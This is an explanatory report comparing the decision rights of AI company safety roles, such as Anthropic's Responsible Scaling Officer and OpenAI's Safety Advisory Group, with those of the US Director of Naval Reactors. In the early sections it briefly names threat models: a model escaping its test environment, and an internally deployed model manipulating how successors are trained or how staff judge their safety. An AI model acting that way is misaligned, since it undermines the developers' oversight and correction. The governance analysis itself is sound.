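# Who can stop a frontier AI model: the decision rights of AI company safety roles compared with Naval Reactors

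## What does it mean to say that a safety role can block a decision?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Since 2021, several companies that build these models have appointed officers and set up committees and boards to examine the models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, before the company trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. Each of these officers and bodies has a decision right, meaning a recognised power to settle a question or to take a stated part in settling it. These rights differ greatly, and only some allow the holder to block an action, which means to stop it, permanently or until some condition is met, against the wishes of those who want it.

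Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the company's policy on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) consists of company leaders who review models and safeguards and make recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees OpenAI's safety decisions. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviews research and projects against Google's AI Principles. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021 to review frontier models before release.

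These five are measured here against the Director of Naval Reactors, who heads the joint Navy and Department of Energy organisation responsible for US naval nuclear propulsion and is accountable for every reactor in the US Navy. The office is a useful benchmark because it combines line authority, which is command over a programme's people, money and work, with technical authority, which is the power to set technical requirements, decide whether a design meets them, and grant waivers. It therefore marks the strong end of the range, though differences between reactors and AI models limit the comparison.

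### Safety frameworks

The Anthropic and OpenAI roles rest on a safety framework, a company's published policy on severe AI risks. A framework usually lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the tests for them, the protections a dangerous model needs, and who makes the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of the three areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, relies less on fixed lists of controls, which the company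 came to consider too rigid for future models. Instead, Anthropic explains its reasoning about risk in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was doing so, which means that rules taken from the 2025 text may be out of date.

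### Four decisions in a model's life

Companies once concentrated their reviews on release. By November 2026, OpenAI described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Another decision comes after release, when the company wants to relax a protection.

The first decision is whether to start or continue a training run. Pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, is expensive to interrupt or postpone. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and improve alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions), according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety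 concerns*. The argument for reviewing a model this early is that a sufficiently capable one may do harm before any customer uses it, for example if it breaks out of its test environment or someone steals it. OpenAI's framework therefore requires the company to halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September 2026, for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*.

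Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without release. Outsiders may not know that it has happened, and a framework that covered only releases would miss it. A model used internally may write the code, run the experiments and help produce the evidence on which people judge its successor. One danger Anthropic tracks is that a model with such access could manipulate how later systems are trained or how staff assess their safety. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after finishing a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. During the wait, staff may still use the model for safety and security research if the company has found it safe to use internally.

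A company can release a model in several ways. It can give the model to a few testers, sell access through its own servers, or publish the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall them. A reviewer may accept one kind of release and object to another. OpenAI's advisory group, for instance, can propose different deployment conditions when it finds the safeguards for a planned release too weak.

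The last decision, loosening a safeguard after release, is the easiest to overlook because the model itself may not change. The company might relax a filter or let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. OpenAI treats fine-tuning access, the publication of weights and significant new features as grounds for a new review if they mean the existing assessment no longer reasonably applies. It may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic undertakes either to keep its practices in line with the protections in its Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures, but it generally reports them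 afterwards, and a duty to do that does not by itself give anyone the power to stop a change.

### One disagreement under six rights

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday, but its safety reviewer has test results in which ordinary users get the model to help with a cyberattack. The reviewer rejects the release and wants two weeks to fix the problem. The chief executive approves it anyway, believing monitoring will catch the abusers.

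| The reviewer's right | What it consists of | What happens on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | The chief executive must hear the reviewer before deciding | The model goes out |
| Recommending | The reviewer gives a formal recommendation, which the chief executive may reject | The model goes out over a stated objection |
| Delaying | The reviewer can hold the release for a limited time | Nothing goes out until the time expires; then the chief executive can proceed |
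| Approving jointly | The release needs the consent of both | Nothing goes out while either refuses |
| Approving alone | The reviewer alone decides whether the model is safe enough to release | Nothing goes out unless the reviewer relents or a higher power overrules the decision |
| Owning the work | The reviewer commands the staff, budget and schedule | Nothing goes out, and the reviewer orders the repair |

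Consultation and recommendation are both advisory, so the decision-maker may reject what the reviewer says. But a recommendation is worth more than a consultation because it commits the reviewer to a position. If the company keeps a record, a board or an investigator can later see that the chief executive went ahead against advice.

Approval rights are different in kind because the action may not go ahead without the holder's consent. In the example, the release is stopped whether the reviewer's approval is joint or sole. If the two people swapped opinions, so that the chief executive was worried and the reviewer was not, joint approval would still stop the release. Sole approval by the reviewer would settle the safety question in favour of going ahead, although the chief executive might then hold the model back for some other reason. Joint approval also needs careful drafting, because a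 rule that two people "decide together" may mean that each has a veto, or only that they should try to agree before the more senior of them decides. Anthropic's policy gives the final determination to the chief executive and the RSO, with no rule for a disagreement between them.

A power to delay is weaker than a veto, but even a few weeks matter in this industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's six-week postponement "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, WPXI reported. A rule can also impose a delay without a reviewer, as in Anthropic's 14-day trial. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, of roughly 60 to 90 days, before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve the next one, and to let a public agency extend it, according to Mynavi News. OpenAI, by contrast, expressly denies its advisory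 group the power to "filibuster," and the company's leadership can decide without the group's participation.

A safety role has the most control when it owns the work. A reviewer with sole approval can refuse a release but may have no engineers to fix the model and no money for better tests, so the same model may come back for approval with the same results. An owner can change the model, but also answers for the schedule and the budget and ends up judging their own work, which is the reason for having a separate reviewer. Neither arrangement is plainly safer. Much depends on whether the owner has reason to put safety ahead of delivery, and on who else is checking the work.

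### Six questions for comparing the roles

A title such as "council" or "officer" reveals very little about which of these rights somebody holds. The answers to six questions reveal more.

1. What triggers the review? A veto over releases is no help with a model that never leaves the building, and whoever decides that a model falls outside the rules can avoid the review altogether. Under OpenAI's framework, that decision belongs to the advisory group in ambiguous cases.

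2. What right does the body have at that point? The same body may approve one thing and merely advise on another, so the answer has to be specific to the decision.

3. What happens by default if the body is silent or split? If work stops until the body agrees, inaction favours caution. If work continues until the body objects, a missed meeting can amount to permission.

4. Who can overrule it? To overrule is to set a decision aside by a higher power while leaving the person who made it in post. It matters whether the higher power can overturn only a refusal, or also a decision to go ahead.

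5. Who appoints and removes its members? A chief executive who cannot overrule a reviewer may still be able to replace the reviewer with someone more agreeable.

6. What document does the right rest on? A statute, a contract between companies, a board resolution and a voluntary policy differ in who can change them and in who can complain when the company ignores them.

These questions interact. A reviewer might have sole authority to approve every release, with no appeal, but under a policy that the chief executive can quickly change. That reviewer's position would be less secure than that of an adviser whose role is fixed in law, even though the adviser could never stop a release alone.

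### Written power and practical power

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Written rights set out what a company must do, but its willingness depends on people and circumstances, so a safety role can be stronger or weaker in practice than its description.

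An adviser can have more influence than the written policy suggests if the advice is hard to reject. OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and Anthropic promises to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 staff. A chief executive who dismissed a serious warning would probably have to defend the choice to colleagues, some of whom might resign or speak publicly. A respected reviewer with no veto might therefore win most disagreements, many of them before anyone writes a formal recommendation.

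A reviewer with a strong formal right to block a decision may still have little practical power. The reviewer may see the evidence only just before a launch, depend on the chief executive for reappointment, or lack the staff to find the problem. Staffing at OpenAI became a public dispute in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July; OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Whichever account is right, staffing affects practical power because the advisory group relies on staff to produce reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards. A company could weaken a reviewer by cutting those staff, without changing any written right.

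A pause can also come from outside a safety role. Anthropic (2026) states that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not require it. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay, he presented it as a choice to meet a higher standard, not as a response to a particular incident. The delay is good evidence that the company will sometimes give something up for safety, but weak evidence about the RSO's power to block, because Amodei, the chief executive, wanted the delay. Testing that power would require a case in which he wanted to go ahead.

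## What can the Director of Naval Reactors decide, and who can overrule the Director?

The Director of Naval Reactors decides how the US Navy designs, builds, runs, repairs and disposes of its reactors, sets the safety standards for that work, and has a say in who operates the reactors. The Secretaries of the Navy and Energy can end a Director's term early only if both agree. No provision in the governing texts expressly gives the Director the power to stop a ship or shut down a reactor. The Director also has no authority over where the ships go, how many the Navy buys or how much money Congress provides.

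### The legal basis

The programme has belonged to two agencies almost from the start. In 1946 Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, while the Navy remained responsible for ships. Hyman Rickover, then a captain in the Navy's Bureau of Ships, needed both agencies to build a nuclear submarine. The Navy made him head of a new Nuclear Power Branch on August 4, 1948, and by 1949 he had secured an agreement between the Navy and the commission, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). He ran the programme for more than 33 years. In the 1970s the commission's share of it passed to what became the Department of Energy. The U.S. Code's *Naval reactor and military application programs* (1977), the provision that moved it there, makes a single division responsible for research, design, development,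 health and safety.

President Ronald Reagan set out the Director's powers in Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), which he signed on February 1, 1982, the year Rickover retired. Reagan's stated purpose was to preserve the structure, policies and practices the programme had already developed, so the order largely put in writing an arrangement Rickover had built over three decades.

A president can normally revoke an executive order by signing another. But in 1984 Congress provided that this order would stay in force until changed by law, so a later president who wants to rewrite the Director's duties in effect needs an act of Congress. For years the provision was section 2511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, and some official descriptions still use that number. In December 2025 Congress repealed that section and restated it as section 6102 of title 10, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*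 (2025), without changing the Director's duties.

The Director's position changed in 1999, when Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the Department of Energy, and put the department's naval reactor work under it. The Director now also serves as a deputy administrator of NNSA, under section 2406 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* (1999). Apart from such adjustments, the 1982 order still applies.

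### The duties one by one

Under the order, each Secretary assigns the Director a list of duties. The two lists overlap almost completely, so the Director can act for whichever department a task belongs to. The table pairs these duties with examples of current practice from the Department of Energy's account, NNSA's *Powering the Navy* and the current Director's April 2026 Senate testimony, Houston's *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026).

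| Duty | What the Director is responsible for under the order | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Research, development, design and specification of propulsion plants | Headquarters engineers set the specifications; dedicated laboratories develop the technology |
| Construction | Procurement, construction, inspection and installation | Headquarters representatives monitor work at shipyards and main contractors |
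| Testing | Testing and certification | The Director led the sea trials of two new submarines in 2025 |
| Operation | Operating practices and procedures | Headquarters makes the major technical decisions; laboratories answer ships' technical questions |
| Maintenance | Overhaul, refuelling, maintenance and supply | Four public and two private shipyards do the heavy work |
| Disposal | The final disposition of plants and their components | Naval Reactors handles spent fuel in Idaho and clears old reactor sites |
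| Safety | Reactor safety and radiation control, including writing and enforcing standards | Headquarters applies its own radiation limits and audits |
| Training | The Navy's nuclear schools and training on land-based reactors | The programme trains every nuclear operator in the fleet |
| Personnel | "Assistance and concurrence" in choosing, qualifying and assigning nuclear staff | The Director interviews hundreds of officer candidates |

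The Director both writes the programme's safety rules and enforces them. This authority let Naval Reactors limit its staff's radiation doses to 5 rem a year without legislation, more than two decades before the federal government adopted the same limit in 1994. According to NNSA, nobody in the programme has exceeded that dose in any year since 1968. The Director could in principle also relax one of the programme's own rules, though not below any legal minimum that applies to it.

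The word "concurrence" in the last row of the table is the closest the order comes to an express approval right. The requirement covers the people who report to the Director and also those who supervise, operate or maintain the plants, most of whom work for other parts of the Navy. If the Director does not concur, the Navy has no clear authority under the order to put that person in charge of a reactor. This applies even to the captain of a nuclear submarine, who is responsible for its reactor. According to the Department of Energy, officers in the programme must pass an engineering examination that Naval Reactors headquarters administers, and anyone taking command of a nuclear-powered ship must also complete a course there. A Director who thinks an officer unfit to oversee a reactor can therefore act long before the officer is given that responsibility.

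### An owner with a safety duty

The Director is part of the reactor programme, not an outside reviewer. Under the order, the Director directly supervises the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, the prototype plants on land and the facility that examines used reactor cores. The laboratories alone have nearly 8,000 staff. The government owns them, and Naval Reactors selects the contractors that run them. If a design fails a safety check, the Director can order the laboratory to redesign it, and can also change the test programme and move money to pay for the work.

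The Energy Department's share of that money was $2.134 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the department's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The administration asked Congress for $2.394 billion for fiscal year 2027. The Navy pays for other parts of the work from its own budget, including the electric-drive propulsion system for the new Columbia-class submarines.

These accounts cover the beginning and the end of a reactor's life. In the 2026 budget, $67.5 million went to technology for a future submarine and $186 million to managing spent fuel. Another $32.9 million went to removing the fuel from a prototype reactor in New York state and laying up the plant, after $70.1 million for the same job the year before. Houston put the programme's outstanding environmental liabilities at about $7 billion. An organisation that has to pay for dismantling its own reactors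 has some reason to think about disposal when it designs them. The incentive is weaker for an individual Director, who will usually have left the job decades before the dismantling has to be paid for.

The Director's line authority has limits even within nuclear propulsion. Private companies own two of the six shipyards that work on nuclear ships, and the yards also build or repair hulls, weapons and living quarters, which are unrelated to the reactor. At the shipyards, the Director has something closer to technical authority. Headquarters sets the requirements for nuclear work and has its own staff on site to check that the yard meets them, but it does not run the yard.

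Rickover justified concentrating so much authority in one office by arguing that only an individual can bear responsibility, and that delegating a task does not reduce the responsibility of the person who delegates it. He held that if something goes wrong, there should be somebody to point to. The arrangement also means the person who judges a plant's safety has a stake in its success. The Department of Energy says the programme's purpose is to provide the country with "the most capable warships in the world," and lists military capability and reliability in combat alongside safety among the requirements for a propulsion plant.

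### Appointment, term and access

The two Secretaries each appoint the Director for their own department with the President's approval, which the Navy Secretary seeks through the Secretary of Defense. They may choose a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired, but the person must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. A president who wanted a more compliant Director could not install a political ally with no knowledge of reactors without ignoring the order.

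An officer appointed as Director is due to be nominated for admiral, the Navy's four-star rank. In the Navy, the Director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, its most senior officer, and has direct access to the Secretary of the Navy. In the Department of Energy, the original order placed the Director under an assistant secretary. Since the 1999 law took effect in March 2000, the Director has reported to the Energy Secretary through the head of NNSA, but also has direct access to the Secretary. The order also gives the Director direct access to the people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants. The Director can therefore hear about a problem from the engineers who found it and take it to either Secretary without going through the officials in between.

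The Director's term is eight years. Frank Bowman (1996 to 2004) and Kirkland Donald (2004 to 2012) served full terms, but John Richardson left in 2015, after three years, to become Chief of Naval Operations. Houston was in his third year when he testified in April 2026. A Director who serves the full term will usually outlast the officials who made the appointment, and has less need than most officers to please a superior to get another posting.

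The Navy and Energy Secretaries can together end the Director's term early or extend it, and the order does not require them to give a reason. The Director is protected because both must agree. If the Navy wanted a submarine at sea by summer and the Director insisted on months of further testing, the Navy Secretary could not dismiss the Director over it without persuading the Energy Secretary, who runs a different department and does not need the submarine. The Director has much less protection from a President determined to replace them, because both Secretaries serve at the President's pleasure.

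### Can the Director stop a ship?

The order does not contain the words "stop," "halt" or "shut down." Any power to block an action has to be inferred from the Director's duties, and that inference is stronger at some stages of a ship's life than at others.

The Director in effect has the right to approve bringing a new reactor into service, although the order does not say what happens when a plant lacks a certificate. The order makes the Director responsible for certification, the formal finding that a plant meets its requirements, and for inspection, installation and testing. If the Director withholds certification, no other office has the duty to supply it. The same reasoning applies, less clearly, after an overhaul or a refuelling. In all these cases, the default is to keep the reactor out of service until the Director approves it.

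A ship already in service is a harder case, because it will keep operating unless somebody intervenes. The Director controls operating practices and procedures, and could use them to restrict how a crew runs its plant or to require an inspection before the crew next starts it. Houston's testimony contains a hint that technical doubts can lead to such restrictions. Arguing for a new facility to examine used reactor cores, he told senators that without it "current fleet operations may be restricted or limited when issues arise." He did not say who would impose the limits.

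Suppose Naval Reactors finds a suspect valve in a class of submarines and wants each boat inspected in port, but a fleet commander wants one of them to leave on patrol. The commander might appeal to the Chief of Naval Operations, who is the Director's superior in the Navy. But the order makes the Director responsible for reactor safety and creates no process for the Chief of Naval Operations to hear appeals on technical questions. The order does not make the Director's decision final, either. The Director could take the matter to the Secretary of the Navy and, on the Department of Energy side of the programme, to the Secretary of Energy. If they could not settle it, the President could do so as commander in chief, and a presidential instruction to sail would overrule the Director on that voyage.

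So the Director's power to block is real but inferred, and it is strongest before a reactor starts up. In practice, a dispute might never test this power, because a fleet commander who sailed with a known reactor defect, against the written advice of the officer responsible for reactor safety, would bear the blame for anything that followed.

### What the Director does not control

The Director's duties concern propulsion, and other people decide what the ships are for, which ones to build and where to send them. In May 2026 the Navy disclosed in its long-term shipbuilding plan that its planned Trump-class battleships would have nuclear propulsion, as TWZ's *Nuclear-Powered Trump Class Battleships Will Reverse One Of The Navy's Largest Mistakes* (2026) reported. If the ships go ahead, the Director will be responsible for their reactors, but the decision to use nuclear propulsion is a matter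 of naval policy.

Other officials manage the shipbuilding programmes. ExecutiveGov's *Rear Adm. Jonathan Rucker Named Navy PAE Maritime* (2026) describes an office that oversees the construction of surface ships, including aircraft carriers, and a separate manager for submarines. These officials coordinate the design, construction and delivery of whole ships, of which the propulsion plant is one part. A delay in certifying a reactor therefore disrupts their schedules, and a late hull can hold up a reactor that is ready.

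Congress authorises the ships, as it did the USS Nimitz in 1967, and its control over funding also gives it a say in how Naval Reactors operates. The largest construction project in the 2027 request is a building in Idaho for handling spent fuel. The administration wanted $692 million for it, up from $424 million the year before. Houston told the Senate that he had found savings elsewhere to partly offset the increase, but that the project would need the full amount to stay on schedule. Congress could refuse that amount. It could also cut the headquarters staff, whose account received $61.5 million in both 2025 and 2026.

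The programme depends on a reactor it does not run, the Advanced Test Reactor, to test fuel and materials. The reactor belongs to another part of the Department of Energy, though Naval Reactors contributed $96.7 million to its operation in 2026. Naval Reactors officials told congressional auditors that the reactor's age was making it increasingly difficult to meet their testing requirements, according to GAO's *Action Needed to Approve Advanced Test Reactor Spent Fuel Plan* (2026). The Director can decide what tests a new fuel must pass, but cannot alone guarantee that there will be somewhere to carry them out.

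### Outside review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and can refuse a licence, but it has no such power over the Energy Department's defence facilities. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025) bars the government from spending money on anything related to the commission licensing them. The restriction does not name Naval Reactors, but it appears to cover the programme's laboratories and land-based prototypes, because they are Energy Department sites that do defence work. Its terms do not extend to the Navy's ships, for which the Director sets and enforces the standards under the executive order. Because the restriction concerns licensing, it does not obviously prevent the commission from giving advice.

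Environmental regulators have more authority over the programme. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state officials inspect the laboratories and prototype sites under federal laws on air, water and hazardous waste. The EPA and state and local governments also conduct their own surveys for radioactivity around ships and support facilities, and NNSA reports that they have found no discernible effect on the environment. In a few cases, the programme has needed outside agreement before it could proceed. In 1996, for example, the EPA and the states concerned independently checked the former naval shipyards at Charleston and Mare Island and agreed to their release from Naval Reactors' radiological controls. These reviews cover what leaves a site or remains in the ground, not whether a reactor's design is safe to operate.

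The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its report on the Advanced Test Reactor shows that GAO can get Naval Reactors officials to discuss their difficulties and can present its findings to the committees that control the budget. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them. Houston has also commissioned independent reviews of the Idaho project's cost and schedule. These may well be useful to him, but the Director can decline to follow them.

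Nobody outside the programme has a routine veto over decisions about the technical safety of a naval reactor. The Secretaries, the President and Congress can all intervene, but they would rely on Naval Reactors for much of the expertise they needed to do so.

### Decisions on record

An owner can settle a technical question by building both options, as Rickover did with two early kinds of reactor. In 1949 his organisation contracted with Westinghouse to develop a pressurised-water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the core. The next year it contracted with General Electric to find out whether a reactor cooled by liquid metal could also drive a ship. The USS Nautilus went to sea with the pressurised-water reactor in 1955, and the USS Seawolf followed with the liquid-metal one in 1957. Seawolf's plant worked until the ship's first refuelling, according to the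 Department of Energy, but experience with the two ships favoured pressurised water, and every later American nuclear warship has used it. A reviewer could have rejected the liquid-metal design on paper, but Rickover had the authority and the budget to build it, compare it with the alternative and then drop it.

Naval Reactors' line authority lets it replace the company that employs the laboratories' scientists. In July 2018, after an open competition, it chose Fluor Marine Propulsion to run the laboratories in place of Bechtel Marine Propulsion, with a handover due to take about three months. Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion* reports that the contracts were worth about $30 billion over ten years if the government took up every option, which is the largest documented sum.

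More recently, Naval Reactors prepared two ageing attack submarines, the USS Cheyenne and the USS Hampton, for more years of service. It had not refuelled a submarine of their class for nearly 15 years, and the new cores had been in storage for several decades. Under the order, the Director decides whether fuel of that age is fit to put in a warship. The work on Hampton finished almost four weeks early, according to *Adm. Houston Visits PNSY, Recognizes Team Excellence*, a release from DVIDS, the military's news service. In this case, the Director's technical authority helped the Navy get the additional submarines it wanted.

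These decisions are good evidence that the Director commands the programme. We can infer little from them about the Director's power to block, because none of them involved the Director holding back a ship that a fleet commander was trying to send to sea.

### Rickover's removal

Rickover retired from the Navy at 82, after 63 years in uniform, and "only when forced to do so," according to *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Williams, 2026). Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, does not say who forced Rickover out. *Naval Nuclear Power*, a history on a website about the submarine USS Albuquerque, attributes the pressure to John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy.

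By then Rickover had a good deal of informal protection, because members of Congress admired him, the public knew his name, and he had personally interviewed every officer in the nuclear programme. But Williams, a former submarine officer who counts Rickover among his heroes, writes that much of the Navy and the defence industry despised him. Rickover's departure shows that civilian superiors could remove even a Director with this standing. It is much weaker evidence that they could overrule one, because neither account links it to a particular decision about reactor safety.

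Rickover's removal also took place under the old arrangements, because the executive order took effect only as he was leaving. Today, a Navy Secretary would need the Energy Secretary's agreement to cut short a Director's term. It would be easier to wait for the eight-year term to end, since an extension also needs both Secretaries' consent and either can refuse. A future Director could stay for three decades, as Rickover did, only if successive Secretaries in both departments kept agreeing to extensions.

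### The safety record

Williams wrote in July 2026 that American ships had travelled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Department of Energy's figures for the end of 2024 were 177 million miles, 97 operating reactors and more than 7,600 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A later Navy release, DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, gives a total of 273 reactors over the programme's history.

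The record is impressive, but its central claim comes from the agencies responsible for the programme. The surveys by the EPA and by state and local governments support the environmental part of that claim, but they cannot establish that no reactor accident ever happened aboard a ship. The claim covers only reactor accidents and harmful releases, not fires, collisions or sinkings from other causes. The programme does release some radioactivity, and NNSA compares its total annual release of long-lived gamma radioactivity to that of one typical commercial reactor.

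It is difficult to judge how much of this is due to the Director's authority. The Department of Energy credits strong central technical leadership, thorough training, cautious design and operation, and an insistence on high standards. Rickover introduced all of these together, and his successors have kept them all. The Navy has never run its reactors with the same training and cautious designs but a weaker Director, so there is no way to separate their effects.

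## Can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer stop a model?

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can probably stop a model by refusing to approve it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest published version, makes the RSO's approval part of the company's decisions about developing and deploying models. But the RSO shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy has no rule for settling disagreements between them. It also doesn't prevent the company from replacing an RSO who refuses. In one situation, the decision also needs the agreement of Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of the board.

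### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff," lists six duties and leaves room for others.

| Duty | Kind of right | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Propose updates to the policy when needed | A share in changing the rules | Indirect, since the board approves any change |
| Approve relevant development or deployment decisions, based on the company's risk assessments | Approval | The RSO may be able to block the model |
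| Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy | Review | The RSO can object, but the policy does not make the contract depend on the RSO's consent |
| Oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources | Oversight | The RSO can press for staff and better tests but does not command the budget |
| Receive and address reports of possible breaches | Investigation | The RSO can find that a decision broke the rules |
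| Make judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies | Interpretation | The RSO can take a view on whether a rule covers the model |

Only the duty on development and deployment amounts to an approval right. Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant." Releasing a much more capable model must count as relevant, but loosening a filter for one group of customers might not.

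The RSO's duty to review contracts matters because refusing a deployment can be expensive once Anthropic has promised it to a customer. Suppose a large customer wants to run a model without the usual safeguards that keep it from helping with biological weapons. The RSO would compare the contract with the policy and could object before anyone signed it. If Anthropic signed anyway, the RSO might still refuse to approve the deployment, but Anthropic would then have to break the contract to respect the refusal.

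The power to interpret the policy may matter more than it first appears. Anthropic considers one of its thresholds, on the automation of AI research, met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based this on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluding with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold.

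Both findings can be true, but it is unclear whether a finding about the company's expected progress triggers some of the policy's strictest rules. Those rules apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If such a finding does trigger them, and Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, the company has committed to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can end the delay if it comes to believe that it no longer has a significant lead. The RSO's duties include judgment calls of this kind, but the policy does not make the RSO's interpretation binding on the chief executive.

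### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

The RSO exercises most of their formal power through the Risk Report. The company's specialists first assess the risks and write a draft describing each covered model's capabilities and behaviour, the protections around it, and the risk that remains. They must also say whether the benefits of going ahead justify that risk, and if so, why.

Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. The specialists may revise the report in response but do not have to. However, the policy requires the internal criticism to go to the decision-makers with the report, which makes it harder for the drafters to hide an objection.

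The chief executive and the RSO conduct the final review. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and rule on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Once they have approved the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the LTBT, along with their decisions and the internal criticism. The board and the LTBT therefore ordinarily learn of a decision after it has been made. The directors and trustees can ask questions or object, but the policy does not require the company to wait for their answer.

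Risk Reports are also poorly suited to decisions about particular releases because they appear months apart. Each covers the models the company had on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of a model released between reports if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed for the relevant dangers. For a model it uses only internally, Anthropic publishes one within 30 days of finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy does not set out an approval procedure for these separate analyses.

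For a model that falls between reports, the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions is the main formal check. Anthropic's August report describes a review process before internal deployment. But many of the internal decisions made between reports are discussed in the next Risk Report, which considers in retrospect whether they still appear reasonable. An RSO who doubted a model would need to object when the company made the decision, because criticism in the next report could come after the model had been in use for months.

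### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO "will make the ultimate determination" about a Risk Report and the plans that follow from it. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them, so that phrase has two plausible readings.

The wording suggests that the RSO and the chief executive must both consent. The report goes to both for "final review and approval," and the RSO has a separate duty to approve relevant decisions, which would be a formality if the RSO could not withhold approval. The policy also uses different language for other arrangements. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if it is so "in the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT," which appears to let any one of the four make the finding. When Anthropic chooses external reviewers, it must "consult" the board but "obtain the approval" of the LTBT. The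 policy uses neither "or" nor "consult" for the RSO's part in the final determination. If both must consent, the release planned for Friday in the earlier example stays on hold until the RSO or the chief executive gives way.

The case for the chief executive prevailing is that the chief executive runs the company and the RSO is a member of staff. The policy gives the RSO no right of appeal to the board and does not require work to stop while the two disagree. One could therefore read the "ultimate determination" as a management decision in which the RSO takes part but the more senior person settles any dispute. The RSO would then be an adviser with an unusually prominent role, and Friday's release would go ahead.

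The joint-consent reading fits the text better because it gives effect to every mention of the RSO's approval. But a chief executive who rejected that reading could go ahead, and the RSO would have to find somebody willing to intervene. The duty to inform the board and the LTBT arises only after the chief executive and the RSO approve a report, so a deadlock would not automatically reach either body. The RSO could raise the dispute during the LTBT's regular briefings, take it privately to a director, or treat the chief executive's decision as a breach of the policy.

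Anthropic's November 2026 pause in the general release of new advanced models tests the two readings no better than its pretraining delay did, because Amodei also announced the pause himself (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

### When the board and the trust must both approve

Anthropic might accept that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but still want to proceed and argue that its particular model adds little to the existing danger. The company calls this marginal risk analysis. If such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the LTBT must each explicitly approve the Risk Report.

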